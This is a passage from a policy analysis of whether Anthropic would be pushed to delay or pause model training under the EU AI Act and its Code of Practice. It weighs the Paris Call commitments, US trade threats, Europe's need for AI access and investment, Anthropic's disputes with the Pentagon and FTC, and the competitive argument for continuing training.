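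Anthropic's six-week delay in starting training is close to the 44 days that avoiding a maximum fine would justify, if the fine were certain and a new model brought in a quarter of the company's revenue. The comparison is rough because starting training late does not always delay a release by the same amount. But Anthropic accepted the delay without an order from any regulator, which suggests that concern for safety and for its reputation as a careful company can influence it at least as much as a fine. Anthropic also chose how long to delay, whereas protection against state-backed thieves could take far longer.

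### What the Paris Call adds

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic signed a declaration at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. The French presidency published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Accounts of who signed differ. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. A news report the next day, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), lists six countries and ten companies. It omits Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but adds the Japanese company Sakana AI.

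In one of the two commitments that bear directly on a pause, the developers promise to set up fail-safe mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use", and the text gives pauses as an example. Those are the stages where it is least clear that the AI Act applies. But a company could keep the promise by building a reliable off switch and never using it, because the text does not specify when a developer must stop.

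The signatories also commit to comply strictly, throughout a model's life, with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised. A government could reasonably argue that these standards include the Code, since the member states' representatives on the AI Board endorsed it. If Anthropic departed from the Code in training a model, it might have a good legal defence under the research exemption and still have broken a political promise. Anthropic could answer that the Commission is not a national authority and that the Code is voluntary.

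Developers also promise to disclose the known risks of their models and, where appropriate, to support independent evaluation. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk and no penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power, according to Stanciuc. Of the nine governments on the Dutch list, only those of France, Finland and the Netherlands are in the EU. If Anthropic broke its promise, it would mainly face uncomfortable talks with those governments. That might matter if they were also deciding how hard to press the Commission.

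| Text | What Anthropic said or promised | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement on the Code, July 2025 | It will sign and work with the AI Office | How strict its own Framework will be |
| Policy proposals, June 2026 | Government should be able to block or deter dangerous deployments | Which models are dangerous enough |
| Amodei's essay, November 2026 | Government should be able to block releases, training and internal use | Whether Anthropic would hold back before such a law exists |
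| Paris Call, November 2026 | It will be able to shut models down, disclose known risks and comply with recognised safety standards | When it must shut a model down |

### American trade threats

The European governments that might object to a breach also have to consider the US government, which regards much European regulation of technology companies as unfair. In September 2025, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, President Donald Trump threatened an investigation under Section 301, the part of US trade law that allows retaliation against foreign practices the US considers unfair. In December 2025, the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral AI among the possible targets.

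The pressure increased in July 2026, when 25 US lawmakers urged Trump to act against European digital policies (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*). They wanted a Section 301 investigation into the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*).

Trump responded to the Commission's €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act by ordering an investigation into the EU and considering a tariff (Ingham, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*, 2026). He accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). His tariff threat came just after he had imposed duties of at least 10% on goods from around 60 countries (South China Morning Post, *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU*,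 2026). Separately, he threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that plan new taxes on digital services (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*).

None of these complaints was about the AI Act. In November 2026, the US proposed tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU, over excess industrial capacity (Stan, 2026, *US proposes new tariffs on 14 partners, including China and the EU*). But a large fine on Anthropic or OpenAI would fit the same grievance that Europe takes money from American companies.

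The threats have not stopped the Commission from enforcing its rules. It fined Google again after the September 2025 warning, and its powers over general-purpose models took effect nine days after Trump announced the investigation in July 2026. The pressure is more likely to affect how the Commission ends a case. A tariff would hurt exporters with no connection to AI, and their governments might ask the Commission to accept promises from Anthropic instead of barring a model. Anthropic would benefit from that outcome whether or not it wanted Washington's help.

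### Europe's need for models and money

European governments also want access to the models they regulate. At the 2026 G7 summit in France, Macron urged the United States to share its most advanced AI, according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. A week earlier, the Trump administration had issued a directive barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models.

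A government that fears losing access to a model has less reason to support banning it. This is especially true of models that can find weaknesses in computer systems, because defenders want to use them before attackers do. Anthropic's offer of its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency shows how such access can earn goodwill.

But the directive also shows that Washington can restrict access to Anthropic's models, so Anthropic cannot guarantee it. This gives European governments a reason to depend less on American models however well Anthropic behaves, and a serious breach by Anthropic would strengthen the case for doing so.

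Europe's wish for investment has a similarly mixed effect. When Anthropic announced that it would sign the Code, it cited an estimate that AI could add more than a trillion euros a year to the EU economy by the mid-2030s. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said in November 2026 that Europe needs at least €500 billion to achieve technological sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026). The Commission does not want to scare off American companies that might supply some of that money. But sovereignty means relying less on those companies, so Europe will have less need to tolerate a breach as it builds more of its own technology.

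### What the Digital Omnibus did and did not postpone

The EU has already softened the AI Act once, when the Digital Omnibus amendment of July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. A company might conclude that the EU tends to relax rules that industry finds inconvenient.

But the postponement did not cover the duties on general-purpose models. The amendment is evidence against expecting leniency for Anthropic, because Europe's legislators could have used it to delay or weaken Article 55 but instead left the article unchanged and gave the AI Office more systems to supervise. They also had a practical reason to treat the two sets of rules differently. The technical standards that companies needed for the high-risk rules were late, whereas the Code had been available for a year.

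### Whether Washington would protect Anthropic

If the Commission punished Anthropic, Trump might retaliate, as he threatened to do for Google. He might do so even if his administration did not like Anthropic, because its complaint is about how Europe treats American companies in general, and OpenAI is facing the same European inquiry.

Anthropic's relations with its own government make this protection unreliable. The Pentagon has designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it regards as a danger to national security. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). In August 2026, a California court found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's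 speech. In September, however, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is also investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. It has asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), and has since demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

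The FTC's inquiry is the better evidence that Washington might not help. A government can fight a company over military contracts and still defend it against foreign regulators. American officials will find it harder to call European questions about safety incidents unfair while an American agency is asking about the same subject. They could still object to the size of a European fine, or to any order that kept an American product out of Europe.

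Accepting Washington's protection would also have a political downside, because Anthropic would be relying on opponents of its own proposals to shield it from the kind of oversight it had requested. Trump has dismissed calls for AI regulation, and David Sacks, one of his advisers, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic's disputes at home also make good relations with other governments more valuable to it, so a breach in Europe would probably do it more diplomatic harm.

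### Competitors under the same rules

Anthropic justified dropping its promise to pause by arguing that careful companies would fall behind careless ones. Amodei made a related point in November, writing that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. A law that binds every company addresses this concern, and Article 55 binds Anthropic's main competitors when they sell their most capable models in the EU. If the AI Office held all these companies to the same standard, Anthropic would fall much less far behind by waiting until a safeguard was ready.

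However, the Code lets each signatory write its own Framework, so two companies with equally dangerous models can be bound to stop at different points. If Anthropic required protection against state-backed thieves and a competitor did not, Anthropic would have to wait while the competitor released its model. The signatories of the Paris Call promised to work on a common framework for evaluating models, which might eventually narrow such differences. But Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign the Call.

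The competitive argument for continuing is therefore stronger against some developers than others.

| Competitor | Duties when it releases a model in the EU | What remains of Anthropic's competitive argument |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Google, xAI | Article 55, plus the Code's safety commitments | Their Frameworks may be more lenient |
| Meta | Article 55 only | It has no Framework under the Code that officials could hold it to |
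| A developer that does not sell in the EU | None | The argument applies in full |

The argument is also stronger for training and internal use than for sales, because European law may not apply to any of these companies at those stages. A competitor could use an unreleased model to speed up its research while Anthropic waited. Amodei calls six weeks a "very substantial" delay because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could lose its position if it waited a year.

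Amodei is mainly concerned about Chinese developers, and he wants to combine regulation at home with measures to keep China behind. According to Stanton, these measures include export controls on chips, blocks on remote access to data centres, and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Amodei also calls for strong security for model weights, which is the only one of these measures that the AI Act requires.

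If that security is the missing safeguard, the competitive argument is partly self-defeating. Anthropic might keep training to stay ahead of less careful developers, but a thief working for one of them could steal the finished model and remove its protections, giving that developer its most dangerous model after Anthropic had paid to train it.
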